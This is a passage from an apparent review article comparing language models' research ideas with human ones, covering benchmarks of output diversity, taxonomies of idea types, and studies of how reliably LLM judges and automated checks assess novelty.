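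**Verbalized sampling** asks a model for several answers at once, each with the probability that the model would give it. If one joke about coffee is much more likely than the others, a model asked for a single joke will usually give that one, but a model asked for five has to include others. The user can then pick one at random or choose from the less probable ones. The model generates the stated probabilities as text, so they needn't match the real ones. The lists can also resemble each other. The words within each of GPT-5.4's lists are very different, but nearly all the lists include "quasar". On CREATE, the method lowered scores.

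**Random text** in the input can also make a model's answers more varied. Nagarajan and colleagues put a meaningless random string before each training example, then gave the trained model a new string for each answer. Its answers varied with the string even when it always chose the most probable next word. In the toy tasks this worked about as well as temperature, and sometimes better. They argue that temperature adds randomness at each word, so the model has to keep every possible leap open, whereas a random string can select one leap at the start for the model to carry out. The score counts only valid answers, so the extra variety didn't come from errors. But the model had learned to use the strings in training, so the result doesn't show that typing random characters into an ordinary chatbot would do the same.

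**Asking again with the earlier answers in view** has the best evidence on real questions, as the only one of the four methods in *NoveltyBench* that brought the models level with people. Quality held up too, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro achieving higher utility than the human writers. That comparison probably favors the models, because the quality ratings come from a model trained on people's preferences among chatbot answers. It may well score a polished paragraph about the RAV4 Hybrid above a person's one-word reply, "Prius". The method also works only within one conversation. Two people who each open a new chat are still likely to get the same first answer, and they would have to know to ask for another.

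## How model research ideas differ from human ones

The repeated answers described so far were mostly metaphors, car recommendations and lists of words. Repetition matters more in science, where many researchers now ask models for research ideas. A research idea is a proposed problem and a proposed way of tackling it, before anyone has run an experiment. One common way to get an idea is to combine a problem from one field with a method from another, so a model that is good at distant associations should do well. Researchers first checked this by rating ideas one at a time, and more recently by comparing large collections of ideas from people and models.

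### Ideas from a single keyword

LiveIdeaBench, which supplied the idea scores in the study of word tests, gives a model one scientific keyword, such as "meiosis" or "food science", from which the model must propose an idea in no more than 100 words. The benchmark has 1,180 keywords from 22 fields. Ruan, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024), and *Nature Communications* published the work in 2026. They kept the context minimal because they wanted the model to rely on its own associations. Other tests supply much more context. *IdeaBench* (2025), for example, draws on 2,374 influential papers and the 29,408 works they cite.

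Ten leading language models from early 2025 judge the ideas, although the instructions describe the judges as an expert panel. Three of them, drawn at random, score each idea from 1 to 10 for originality, feasibility and clarity, and no model judges its own ideas. For the fluency score, one judge compares two ideas that a model gave for the same keyword. The pair earns 10 points if the ideas address different problems, 7 if they are different ideas about similar problems, 4 if they are similar and 1 if they are the same. Flexibility is the 30th percentile of a model's results across the keywords, so strong results in a few fields can't make up for weak results in others. The final score is the average of all five.

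Ruan and colleagues stress that these scores only weakly follow general ability. Among 41 models, the correlation with LiveBench, a set of reasoning, coding and mathematics tests, was 0.36, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.62. QwQ-32B-preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, ranked fourth from last on LiveBench but eighth for ideas. High originality also did not guarantee high feasibility. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning had the highest originality score (8.06) but scored only 5.70 for feasibility, while DeepSeek-R1 led on feasibility with 6.52.

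The judges score generously, although they are told to apply the standards of *Nature* or *Science*. For originality, 25 of the 41 models averaged at least 7, which counts as excellent on the judges' scale. Some low scores have little to do with the quality of the ideas. For example, when given the keyword "Nash equilibrium", one model replied with a request for an idea to review. LLM judges also vary in how well they match human reviewers. In tests reported in *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), their agreement with human reviewers on pairs of papers ranged from chance to about 80 percent.

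Six experts on partial differential equations, which describe processes such as heat and fluid flow, rated 22 ideas from 11 models as a check on the panel. The experts agreed well with one another on originality (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on feasibility (0.45). The panel's originality scores closely followed the experts'.

The models' ideas are very similar. Of the first 17 on the published list, 15 propose solving the equations with machine learning, and both exceptions came from OpenAI's o1. Six propose adjusting the resolution of the computing grid during the calculation, and Amazon's Nova Lite proposed this twice in nearly the same words. A judge who sees one such idea at a time might reasonably call it fairly original. Nova Lite's repetition would lower its fluency score, but no score drops because other companies' models made the same proposal.

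### Experts rating ideas blind

In the best-known comparison with people, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (September 2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto used a model that is now far out of date. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, to write one idea each. Seventy-nine people reviewed the ideas, including 24 of the writers, who did not review their own work. All the ideas concerned prompting, or changing a language model's instructions to get better results. The writers chose among seven topics, such as factuality and coding, and had ten days.

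For every human idea, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one on the same topic in the same format. It searched for relevant papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. A program removed near copies, and the model then compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds to choose the best. Si selected a second set of the model's ideas by hand. Before the review, a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test of the rewritten proposals, experts who tried to tell model ideas from human ones were right half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

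The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas | Model ideas, chosen by the model | Model ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues analyzed the reviews in three ways, treating each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. In all three, both sets of model ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas for novelty, and the set that Si chose also scored significantly higher for excitement. The human ideas were not the writers' best, though. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and they spent 5.5 hours on average. The writers rated their submissions at about the top 43 percent of their own past ideas, so reviewers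 were comparing typical human ideas with model ideas selected from thousands.

The reviewers' comments help to explain the scores. They found the human ideas better grounded in existing work but often incremental, with some just combining two known techniques. They found many of the model ideas vague. One model proposal included a step called "Constellation Formation", and the reviewer couldn't tell how to calculate the weighted sum it needed. An idea like this can look new partly because nobody has worked out its details. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) found that when researchers later carried out some of the ideas, the human ones scored higher on many measures.

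Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic remained after the program removed near copies, even though the prompt listed the titles of all the earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. *NoveltyBench* found that showing a model its earlier answers works well for ten answers, but it evidently doesn't keep a model varied for thousands. The figure of 200 may be somewhat too low, because the program dropped any idea whose cosine similarity with an earlier one exceeded 0.8. With thousands of earlier ideas on one narrow topic, even a fairly different idea is likely to match one of them.

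### Sorting ideas by type

Average ratings can't show whether a model's ideas cover the same range as people's. Chen, Zhao and Cohan measured that range in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (July 2026). They used 11,683 published papers, about half from the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and half from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. A language model summarized each paper's idea as a motivation and a method. It also identified the earlier works, six on average, that had most directly shaped the idea. A work qualified only if the authors would probably not have had the idea without it.

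Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, but not the paper that built on them, and each proposed one new idea. This gave one human idea and nine model ideas from the same starting point.

Chen and colleagues sorted all the ideas with a taxonomy they had built from American research funders' advice to applicants. It has seven motives for a study: a puzzle or contradiction, a missing explanation, assumptions that are too narrow, missing evidence, a risk of failure, a shortage of resources, and a "bridge opportunity" to connect separate literatures. It also has seven kinds of method: synthesizing existing approaches, extending one to new conditions, making one more robust, deriving something formally, measuring something systematically, building a system, and searching for a better solution. GPT-5.4-mini assigned one main motive and one main method to each idea.

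Bridging was the motive for 12.1 percent of human ideas and, depending on the model, 47.1 to 64.2 percent of model ideas. Synthesis was the method in 5.1 percent of human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 percent of model ideas.

To compare whole distributions, Chen and colleagues used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares:

TVD = ½ × sum over categories of |share among human ideas − share among model ideas|.

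Suppose there were only three motives, and people's ideas were 20 percent bridging, 50 percent explaining and 30 percent reducing risk, while a model's were 60, 30 and 10 percent. The differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.4. This means that 40 of every 100 model ideas, all of them bridging ideas, would have to change category to match the human mix.

Models' research ideas differ from people's in motive almost entirely because models overuse bridging. The distance between models' and people's motives ranges from 0.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.52 for gpt-oss-120b. Bridging is the motive for 64.2 percent of gpt-oss-120b's ideas, 52.1 percentage points more than for people's, which matches its distance of 0.521. For the other eight models, the bridging surplus also equals the distance to within a percentage point, so no model noticeably overuses any other motive.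 The distances for methods are smaller, from 0.21 to 0.39, and overuse of synthesis accounts for between just over half and all of each one.

The table shows some of the models, with the percentage of ideas in each field.

| Source of ideas | Bridging, machine learning | Bridging, natural science | Synthesis, machine learning | Synthesis, natural science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.0 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
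| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7 | 35.2 | 35.5 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.5 | 38.1 | 46.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.9 | 54.2 | 37.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 24.3 | 59.9 | 16.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.3 | 45.2 | 51.1 | 11.3 |

The gap is much larger in machine learning than in natural science, where models mostly use synthesis three to six times as often as people. The second most common motive for models' ideas is a missing explanation. Bridging or a missing explanation motivates 78 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ideas, while a shortage of resources motivates less than 2 percent.

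### Attempts to close the gap

The models might have relied on bridging because abstracts told them too little about the earlier works. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 papers with Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model read the full text of the earlier works, summarized them, and proposed an idea from its summaries. Bridging rose from 46 to 55 percent for Qwen and from 49 to 52 percent for DeepSeek. This doesn't rule out that having the full texts while writing the idea would reduce bridging.

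The wording of the prompt was another possible cause of the bridging. The original prompt described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas" and told it to synthesize the research gap. With more neutral verbs, bridging fell from 49.7 to 44.9 percent for Qwen and rose from 52.2 to 54.5 percent for DeepSeek. The neutral prompt still presented a set of papers and asked for gaps in them, which also encourages the model to connect them.

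Letting the models reason before answering widened the gap. With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that were bridging ideas rose from 49.7 to 71.1 percent, and the share that used synthesis rose from 38.7 to 52.2 percent. The same shares rose less for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 52.2 to 59.1 percent and from 22.5 to 30.7 percent. The extra reasoning seems to have made both models more likely to give their usual answer, rather than helping them think of alternatives and discard the obvious one, though neither is among the strongest reasoning models.

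### Integrating and replacing

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini condense each idea from people, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash into one sentence without technical details, then counted the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2 percent of the Qwen and DeepSeek ideas and 2.4 percent of people's. People were about ten times as likely as these two models to "replace" something (9.1 against 0.9 percent) or "decouple" two things (2.3 against 0.2 percent), and more often "formalized" something.

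Integrating, replacing and decoupling are different kinds of work. In the differential equations example, integrating means joining a neural network to an adjustable grid. Replacing would mean finding the step in an existing solver that fails, say at sharp edges, and substituting something else. Decoupling would mean noticing that one setting controls both speed and accuracy and finding a way to control them separately. A researcher has to know what is wrong with a part to replace or decouple it, while anyone can propose integrating two methods after reading their abstracts.

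The models' ideas also resembled each other more than they resembled the human ones. Given the same earlier works, Qwen's and DeepSeek's ideas had an average cosine similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 between Qwen's and the human idea and 0.78 between DeepSeek's and the human idea. The models repeated certain phrases. They produced 95 percent of the ideas about integrating multi-omics data (combining several kinds of large-scale biological measurement), compared with the roughly two thirds expected if all three sources had mentioned it equally often.

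Weak ideas don't fully explain why models propose so many bridges. GPT-5.4-mini also scored every idea from 0 to 3 on how precisely it identified a bottleneck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and people 2.56, and only 0.1 percent of Claude's ideas looked like superficial combinations, compared with 20.6 percent of Qwen3-8B's. Yet nearly half of Claude's ideas were bridges. A better model apparently proposes better bridges, but not a much larger share of other kinds of ideas.

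### Making links and choosing among them

If models propose links between literatures four or five times as often as published papers do, their main weakness can't be a shortage of associations. They seem to be worse at deciding which links are worth making, or at recognizing when a problem needs something other than a link.

CREATE, the DAT and Kombine don't test whether a model can pick the one connection worth a year of somebody's work. A model could do well on all three and still propose a bridge between ideas for every problem. Training a model to raise these scores might even tilt its research ideas further toward bridges. A more useful test would give the model several true, distant connections, have it choose which to pursue, and score the choice against later research.

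The study's most serious weakness, which could undermine this reading, is that it uses published papers to represent human ideas. Before an idea is published, researchers have chosen it over others, made it work and persuaded reviewers. People may well think of bridging ideas as often as models do and then drop many of them. But for bridging to fall from 47.1 percent, the lowest share for any model, to the papers' 12.1 percent, other ideas would have to reach publication about 6.5 times as often as bridging ideas. Selection that severe would support the view that choosing is the hard part. It would also mean that the study compares models' initial ideas with people's final choices, so it can't show that people brainstorm differently from models.

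The human authors did not do the same task as the models. A researcher given six abstracts and asked for one new idea might also propose combining them. The human authors could draw on their own failed experiments and years of experience. Some may have started by connecting separate lines of work and later presented the paper as fixing a specific fault, because that is easier to defend to reviewers.

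Each model wrote only one idea per set of papers. If bridging is a model's most probable answer, single answers will exaggerate how much bridging dominates its ideas, just as "quasar" dominates GPT-5.4's word lists. Asking for ten ideas, or forbidding bridges, might produce the replacing and decoupling ideas that the model rarely offers first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interactive systems could narrow the gap. Choosing from a larger pool seems to help. In the blind comparison, Si's selection from Claude's ideas scored higher on every measure than the model's own selection, and the two lists shared only 17 of 49 ideas.

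The labels are probably good enough for a gap this large. Two authors checked GPT-5.4-mini's labels on 150 papers and agreed with it at 0.84 for motives and 0.81 for methods, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That likely overstates its accuracy, because they could see its labels while judging and had used the same 150 papers to refine the categories. If a model often uses words such as "unify" and "bridge", its ideas might also get the bridging label when they are about something else. But for the gap to disappear, GPT-5.4-mini would have to mislabel more than a third of all the models' ideas, nearly always in the same direction.

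A surplus of bridges isn't necessarily a fault, because the study didn't measure whether the ideas were good. Swanson thought science had far too few links between literatures, and fish oil for Raynaud's would count as a bridge in this taxonomy. Models could be filling that gap, if someone can sort the useful links from the rest.

Some evidence suggests that this sorting is partly predictable. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) built SciMuse, a system that proposes joint projects for two researchers, so nearly everything it suggests is a bridge. More than 100 research group leaders of Germany's Max Planck Society rated over 4,400 proposals for how interesting they were. Gu and Krenn could predict the ratings better than chance from the positions of the concepts in a network built from 58 million papers. Their raters were more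 senior than those of Si and colleagues, who were mostly PhD students and postdocs. But Gu and Krenn caution that an interesting idea need not be feasible or important. Also, only one of the two researchers rated each project.

### Searching where researchers don't look

A different remedy takes the choice of combination away from the language model. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, look for research directions that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. They call such directions "alien". Their method has four steps:

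1. A language model breaks 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, and a clustering program groups these into 273 recurring "idea atoms".
2. A small model learns which atoms appear together in papers. Its coherence score for a new combination is high if the atoms could plausibly share a paper.
3. Another small model learns which atoms tend to go together in one researcher's work. Its availability score is high if a group of existing authors is well placed to think of the combination.
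4. A program scores all 3.35 million possible triples of atoms, and a language model writes up the best ones as short proposals.

After putting both scores on a common scale, the program ranks the triples by

score = (1 − β) × coherence − β × availability.

At β = 0 the method picks the combinations most like existing papers, and at β = 1 it picks those researchers are least likely to think of. Artiles and colleagues chose β = 0.7.

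They compared 300 of these combinations with 300 that Claude Opus 4.7 chose from the same list of atoms. When they asked Claude for one combination at a time, its 300 choices amounted to about 57 different ideas, after accounting for partial overlaps. When Claude wrote all 300 in one go and could see its earlier choices, the figure rose to 198. The alien method reached 225 and random triples 250. So most of the improvement over asking for one at a time came from showing Claude its earlier choices, which also worked best on *NoveltyBench*.

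The evidence on quality is thinner because it comes from only ten people with postgraduate degrees, who each rated one idea from each method. The alien ideas and Claude's tied at 4.03 on overall quality, random triples scored 3.75, and Gemini's ideas scored 3.68. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up the ideas for all the methods, and a skilled write-up can probably make almost any three techniques sound like a project. Ten ratings per method are too few to separate good combinations from arbitrary ones.

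Artiles and colleagues also tested whether the method could anticipate real papers. They rebuilt it using only papers from before 2025, ranked 1.14 million triples, and compared the top 10,000 with the combinations that appeared in 2025. When ranked by coherence alone, the list contained 762 of the 2,424 combinations from 2025, 36 times as many as expected by chance, but most of these had also appeared in earlier papers. The list contained 29 of the 1,411 entirely new combinations, 2.4 times as many as expected by chance. Giving some weight to unavailability (β = 0.4) raised this to 40, or 3.2 times chance.

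The advantage nearly disappears at higher settings of β. At 0.6, the list contained 16 new combinations, while a random list of the same length would contain about 12. The method's own setting of 0.7 is even further from what existing researchers are likely to do. Artiles and colleagues suggest that such directions need more than a year to appear in print. They may be right, but until those papers appear there is little evidence that the most alien combinations are good ones. Two of the authors also founded Tiptree, a company that sells research-discovery tools.

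A deeper problem with the availability score is that publications record only what worked well enough to publish. A combination can score low because nobody with the right background has thought of it, or because several groups tried it and gave up without publishing. The method moves a model away from popular ideas but doesn't show whether the unpopular ones deserve more attention.

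## How reliably novelty can be judged

A system that proposes hundreds of research ideas also has to choose among them, and it usually leaves the choice to another language model, or to the same one with different instructions. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how 17 automated research systems do this. The AI Scientist, which takes a project from idea to finished paper, searches the literature for up to ten rounds and discards an idea if the model hasn't declared it novel by then. Google's AI co-scientist discards unoriginal hypotheses in a quick first review that relies on the model's memory, before any search. These checks decide which ideas receive computing time and people's attention, so a bad check can waste a good supply of ideas.

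### Why a fairly accurate filter can fail

Suppose a system proposes 100 ideas, five of them good, and a judge classifies 75 percent of the good ideas and 75 percent of the bad ones correctly. On average it accepts 3.75 of the five good ideas. It also accepts a quarter of the 95 bad ones, or 23.75. Only 3.75 of the 27.5 ideas it selects, about 14 percent, are good. In general, if a share g of the ideas is good and the judge is right with probability a,

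share of selected ideas that are good = g × a ÷ (g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − a)).

The filter nearly triples the share, from 5 to 14 percent, but a laboratory that tried every selected idea would still fail about six times in seven. With a judge that is right 90 percent of the time, the share rises to 32 percent, and it reaches half only at 95 percent accuracy. A second judge with the same 75 percent accuracy would also raise the share to 32 percent, provided its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Asking the same judge twice helps less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

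Tests of novelty judges usually contain about as many good ideas as bad ones. In such a test, if a judge is right 75 percent of the time, 75 percent of the ideas it selects are good. This makes the judge look far better than it would be in use, where good ideas are rarer. The assumed rate of five good ideas in 100 is close to the 6.3 percent of hypothesis versions that *DiscoveryRSI* counted as inspiring. Even a perfect judge couldn't widen the narrow range of ideas that models propose.

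### Where judges and experts disagree

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares how language models and experts judge research questions, which are simpler to judge than full ideas because they come before any method. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Language models identified the earlier works that had most influenced each paper and the gaps it set out to fill, then reconstructed its research questions. Six models read the earlier works and wrote five new questions for each reconstructed one. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap.

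For 50 of the questions, two experts also compared the paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. The table shows which question each evaluator found less obvious.

| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question (%) | The paper's question (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| Expert 2 | 38 | 56 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52 | 18 | 30 |

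The judges' preference for GPT-5.5 is weaker than it looks, because the best of five generated questions competed against a single question from the paper. A judge that couldn't tell the six questions apart would rank a generated one first up to five times in six, or 83 percent of the time. Both judges' figures for non-obviousness are therefore compatible with no preference. Gemini does seem to favor the generated questions for addressing a gap, where GPT-5.5 won 89 percent of the comparisons across the benchmark. The experts' preference for the papers' questions is harder to explain this way, and neither judge shared it.

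Agreement on individual questions was also poor. The judges agreed with the experts on 22 to 40 percent of the 50 items, two to four points more than if everyone had answered at random in the proportions shown in the table. The two experts agreed with each other on 60 percent, but would have agreed on about 50 percent if they had answered at random in the same way. So the experts are a weak standard for any single question, although both preferred the papers' questions overall.

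The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the papers the model had read. Semantic distance didn't detect this. With one of Sinhahajari and colleagues' two embeddings, the papers' questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to the background work, slightly higher than any model's. But when the researchers asked which question depended more on a single source, both judges chose GPT-5.5's in more than 80 percent of cases. A judge may do better with a specific question than with a request to rate novelty, which is also the idea behind CREATE's scoring by facts and class sizes.

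The comparison is biased toward the papers, which were among the most cited in their subfields. A model also worded their questions after reading the finished work, and a question written once the answer is known may well look deeper than one written before any research.

### Reluctance to call an idea old

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested whether models can grade novelty on a scale. Their benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave separate scores for novelty. Schopf and Färber averaged these scores and sorted the ideas into five classes, from not novel to highly innovative. Seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, received each test idea with the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers, and had to choose a class and justify the choice.

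No model correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas in the lowest class, and the models mostly chose the third and fourth classes. Schopf and Färber summarize performance on each class with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the ideas a model puts in a class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's ideas that the model finds. On a score combining the two, GPT-5 had the best average over the five classes, 17.2 out of 100. Choosing a class at random would score about 18.5, judging by the number of test ideas in each class. GPT-5's answers were off by 0.93 classes on average, while answering "3" every time would be off by 0.86.

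The models' justifications were much better than their grades. By an automated count, GPT-5's justifications covered about 90 percent of the points reviewers had made about overlap with earlier work. The models could often find this overlap, but they didn't draw the same conclusion from it as the reviewers.

Some of the failure may come from the labels, because the reviewers' scores covered novelty and significance together, while the models' instructions mentioned only novelty. Fifteen ideas are also too few to show that a model never recognizes an unoriginal one. A model that recognized one in ten would still miss all 15 about a fifth of the time, though it is less likely that all seven models would.

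*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026), a follow-up five months later, found nearly the same pattern in six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best average F1 was 17.1. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to identify any ideas in the lowest class, with an F1 of 9.8 in both the lowest and highest classes. But its reported average matches its class scores only if one of those two is actually zero, so this result is uncertain. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of open-weight models at the end of their reasoning. It reached an average F1 of up to 25.2, which is still low but suggests that the models hold some information about novelty that their stated verdicts don't reflect.

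### One sentence in the prompt

For *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) looked for ideas whose novelty was hardly in dispute. They had a language model extract every remark about originality from the ICLR 2026 reviews. An idea counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. This gave 154 novel ideas. They also collected 145 ideas from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, where most reviewers disputed the originality and none praised it.

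For a second comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 154 ideas given only the research area, and the researchers assumed these were less novel than the accepted papers. A computer science professor compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which idea was the model's, and chose the human one every time. The strongest judge had chosen wrongly in 25 of those pairs.

Six OpenAI and Anthropic models served as judges, and the researchers varied one feature of the test at a time. In two of the prompts, they asked which of two ideas was novel. These prompts differed mainly by one sentence, which added that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. GPT-5.4 chose the human idea over the generated one in 93.5 percent of pairs with the sentence and 40.9 percent without it. Its verdicts under the two prompts differed on 55.8 percent of the pairs. For each of those pairs, at least one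 verdict must be wrong, whether or not the labels are correct.

The sentence may work for a reason that has little to do with novelty. In pairs with a generated idea, only the human idea had been through peer review, so a judge could look for the text that resembles a real conference paper. The results fit this explanation. On these pairs, the prompt with the sentence beat the researchers' standard prompt by 7 to 23 points, counting ties as half right. On pairs where reviewers had seen both ideas, it never gained more than about one point.

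Giving the judges more information or letting them reason longer helped little. Adding five related abstracts clearly improved two judges on pairs with generated ideas and left the other four about the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web search, scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Lowering the reasoning setting from high to low usually made little difference, and some judges improved.

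Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases that GPT-5.4 had judged correctly without the abstracts and wrongly with them. In some of them, GPT-5.4 matched each component of a novel idea to a different paper and dismissed the whole as a combination of known parts. By that reasoning, a judge with one paper on fish oil and blood and another on blood and Raynaud's disease could dismiss Swanson's hypothesis. With generated ideas, GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake. Without the abstracts, it had recognized a mixture of familiar techniques, but when it didn't find the whole idea in any of the five abstracts, it concluded that the idea was new.

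The choice of prompt can also change which idea generator appears better. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5's own ideas in 38 percent of pairs under the standard prompt and 67 percent under the prompt that mentions reviewers. Researchers who use one judge and one prompt to conclude that a new system produces more novel ideas could have reached the opposite result with different wording.

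### Hidden borrowing

A model can restate an existing idea in new words, and a reader who doesn't know the original may think the idea is new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 model-written research documents rather than rate how novel they seemed. The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched step by step, or borrowed from it significantly. None of these documents acknowledged its source, and plagiarism detectors missed the borrowing.

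With only 50 documents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 37 percent. People also borrow, so we can't conclude from this figure that models borrow more than people do. But it is a reason to check high novelty ratings, since reviewers who rate an idea from memory will sometimes give credit for somebody else's work.

Liu and colleagues tested whether automatic checks can catch this. They took 95 papers that appeared after March 2026, too late for the judge to have learned them in training, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise each as a new proposal in four ways. The mildest only changed the voice from "we did" to "we propose". The most thorough started from a different problem and removed every name and number. Each check received a disguised proposal and a list of up to 20 papers that included the original. The correct result was to reject the proposal when the original was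 on the list and accept it after the researchers removed the original.

A check that rejects everything would catch every copy, so Liu and colleagues added 400 ideas that the checks should accept. Sonnet 4.6 generated these ideas from 2025 papers. Another model judged that each idea had at least one contribution that researchers later published and none that was already in print. The table shows what seven existing checks and ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own check, rejected.

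| Check | Disguised copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected after the original's removal (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5 |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
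| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5 |

Most of the checks reject either too many ideas or too few. Four reject a large share of ideas that deserve to pass, while ScholarEval and AutoResearchClaw, which compares keywords, reject little or nothing. ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and AI Scientist-v2 have no fixed rule for rejecting an idea, so Liu and colleagues had to supply one, and the results in those three rows depend partly on that choice.

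ClaimNov breaks a proposal into its separate claims, usually two or three, and finds the most similar claims in earlier papers. A small model rates from 1 to 5 how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. The ratings become numbers e from 0 to 1, which the program combines with the closest match counting most:

coverage = (e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ + …) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …).

If the three closest claims have ratings of 5, 3 and 1, the values of e are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the coverage is 1.25 ÷ 1.75, or 0.71. Sonnet 4.6 then reads the matched claims and their ratings and decides whether one earlier paper already does substantially the same thing. It rejected 11.8 percent of the later-published ideas when it read only the nearest abstracts, compared with 1.5 percent when it read the claims. When the analysis accounts for many proposals sharing a source paper, ClaimNov and CoI-Agent are about equally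 good at separating copies from new ideas.

ClaimNov does much worse on naturally occurring overlap than on overlap constructed for the test. When people checked 45 of the later-published ideas, 17 turned out to have already been done, and ClaimNov had accepted all 17. When the sample is weighted to represent all 400 ideas, only about 60 percent are new. Some of the rejections counted as false alarms in the table were therefore correct, and ClaimNov's 1.5 percent false-alarm rate is low partly because it rejects little besides close copies. The test also included the original paper in a short list, whereas in real use it would first have to be found among millions.

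### People disagree too

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. To get reliable labels, Schopf and Färber had to drop the 45 percent of submissions whose scores differed by more than one point. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 model-written proposals for quality, and their scores correlated at only 0.56. The three best LLM judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. On 72 ideas in *InsightPro* (2026), experts correlated with one another at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts at 0.59. Those two figures are averages over six qualities, only one of which was novelty. It seems unfair to call a model unreliable if it agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other.

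But the average of two people's ratings is less noisy than either person's, so it is easier to agree with. In *IdeaScientist*, a third expert as good as the first two would correlate with their average at about 0.63, a little above the best judges. These figures are also for overall quality. In RQ-Bench, where experts and models judged only non-obviousness, the two groups leaned in opposite directions, which random disagreement among people wouldn't produce.

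Some judges also do very well at telling human ideas from generated ones. In the tests by Sternlicht and colleagues, Opus 4.6 chose the human idea in 88 percent of pairs under the standard prompt, counting ties as half, and in every pair under the prompt that mentions reviewers. But those generated ideas came from a weaker model that was given only the name of a research area. Against ideas from GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 made many more mistakes. A filter inside an idea-generating system also has to compare generated ideas with each other, not with human ones. Even if it judged both good and bad ideas correctly 88 percent of the time, only about 28 percent of the ideas it selected would be good if five in 100 were good to begin with.

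A judge can also prefer the human idea for reasons other than its novelty. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) compares 26 pairs, each containing the researchers' own next version of an idea and a version that a model wrote in one attempt from the same starting point. A judge that read only the two texts found the researchers' version more novel in 19 pairs and the model's in three. When a judge first looked up earlier literature for each claim of novelty, it favored the researchers' version in 13 pairs and the model's in nine. With so few pairs, some of the change could be chance, but the researchers' ideas seem to have looked newer from the text alone than they did after a literature search.

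## What happens when model ideas are carried out

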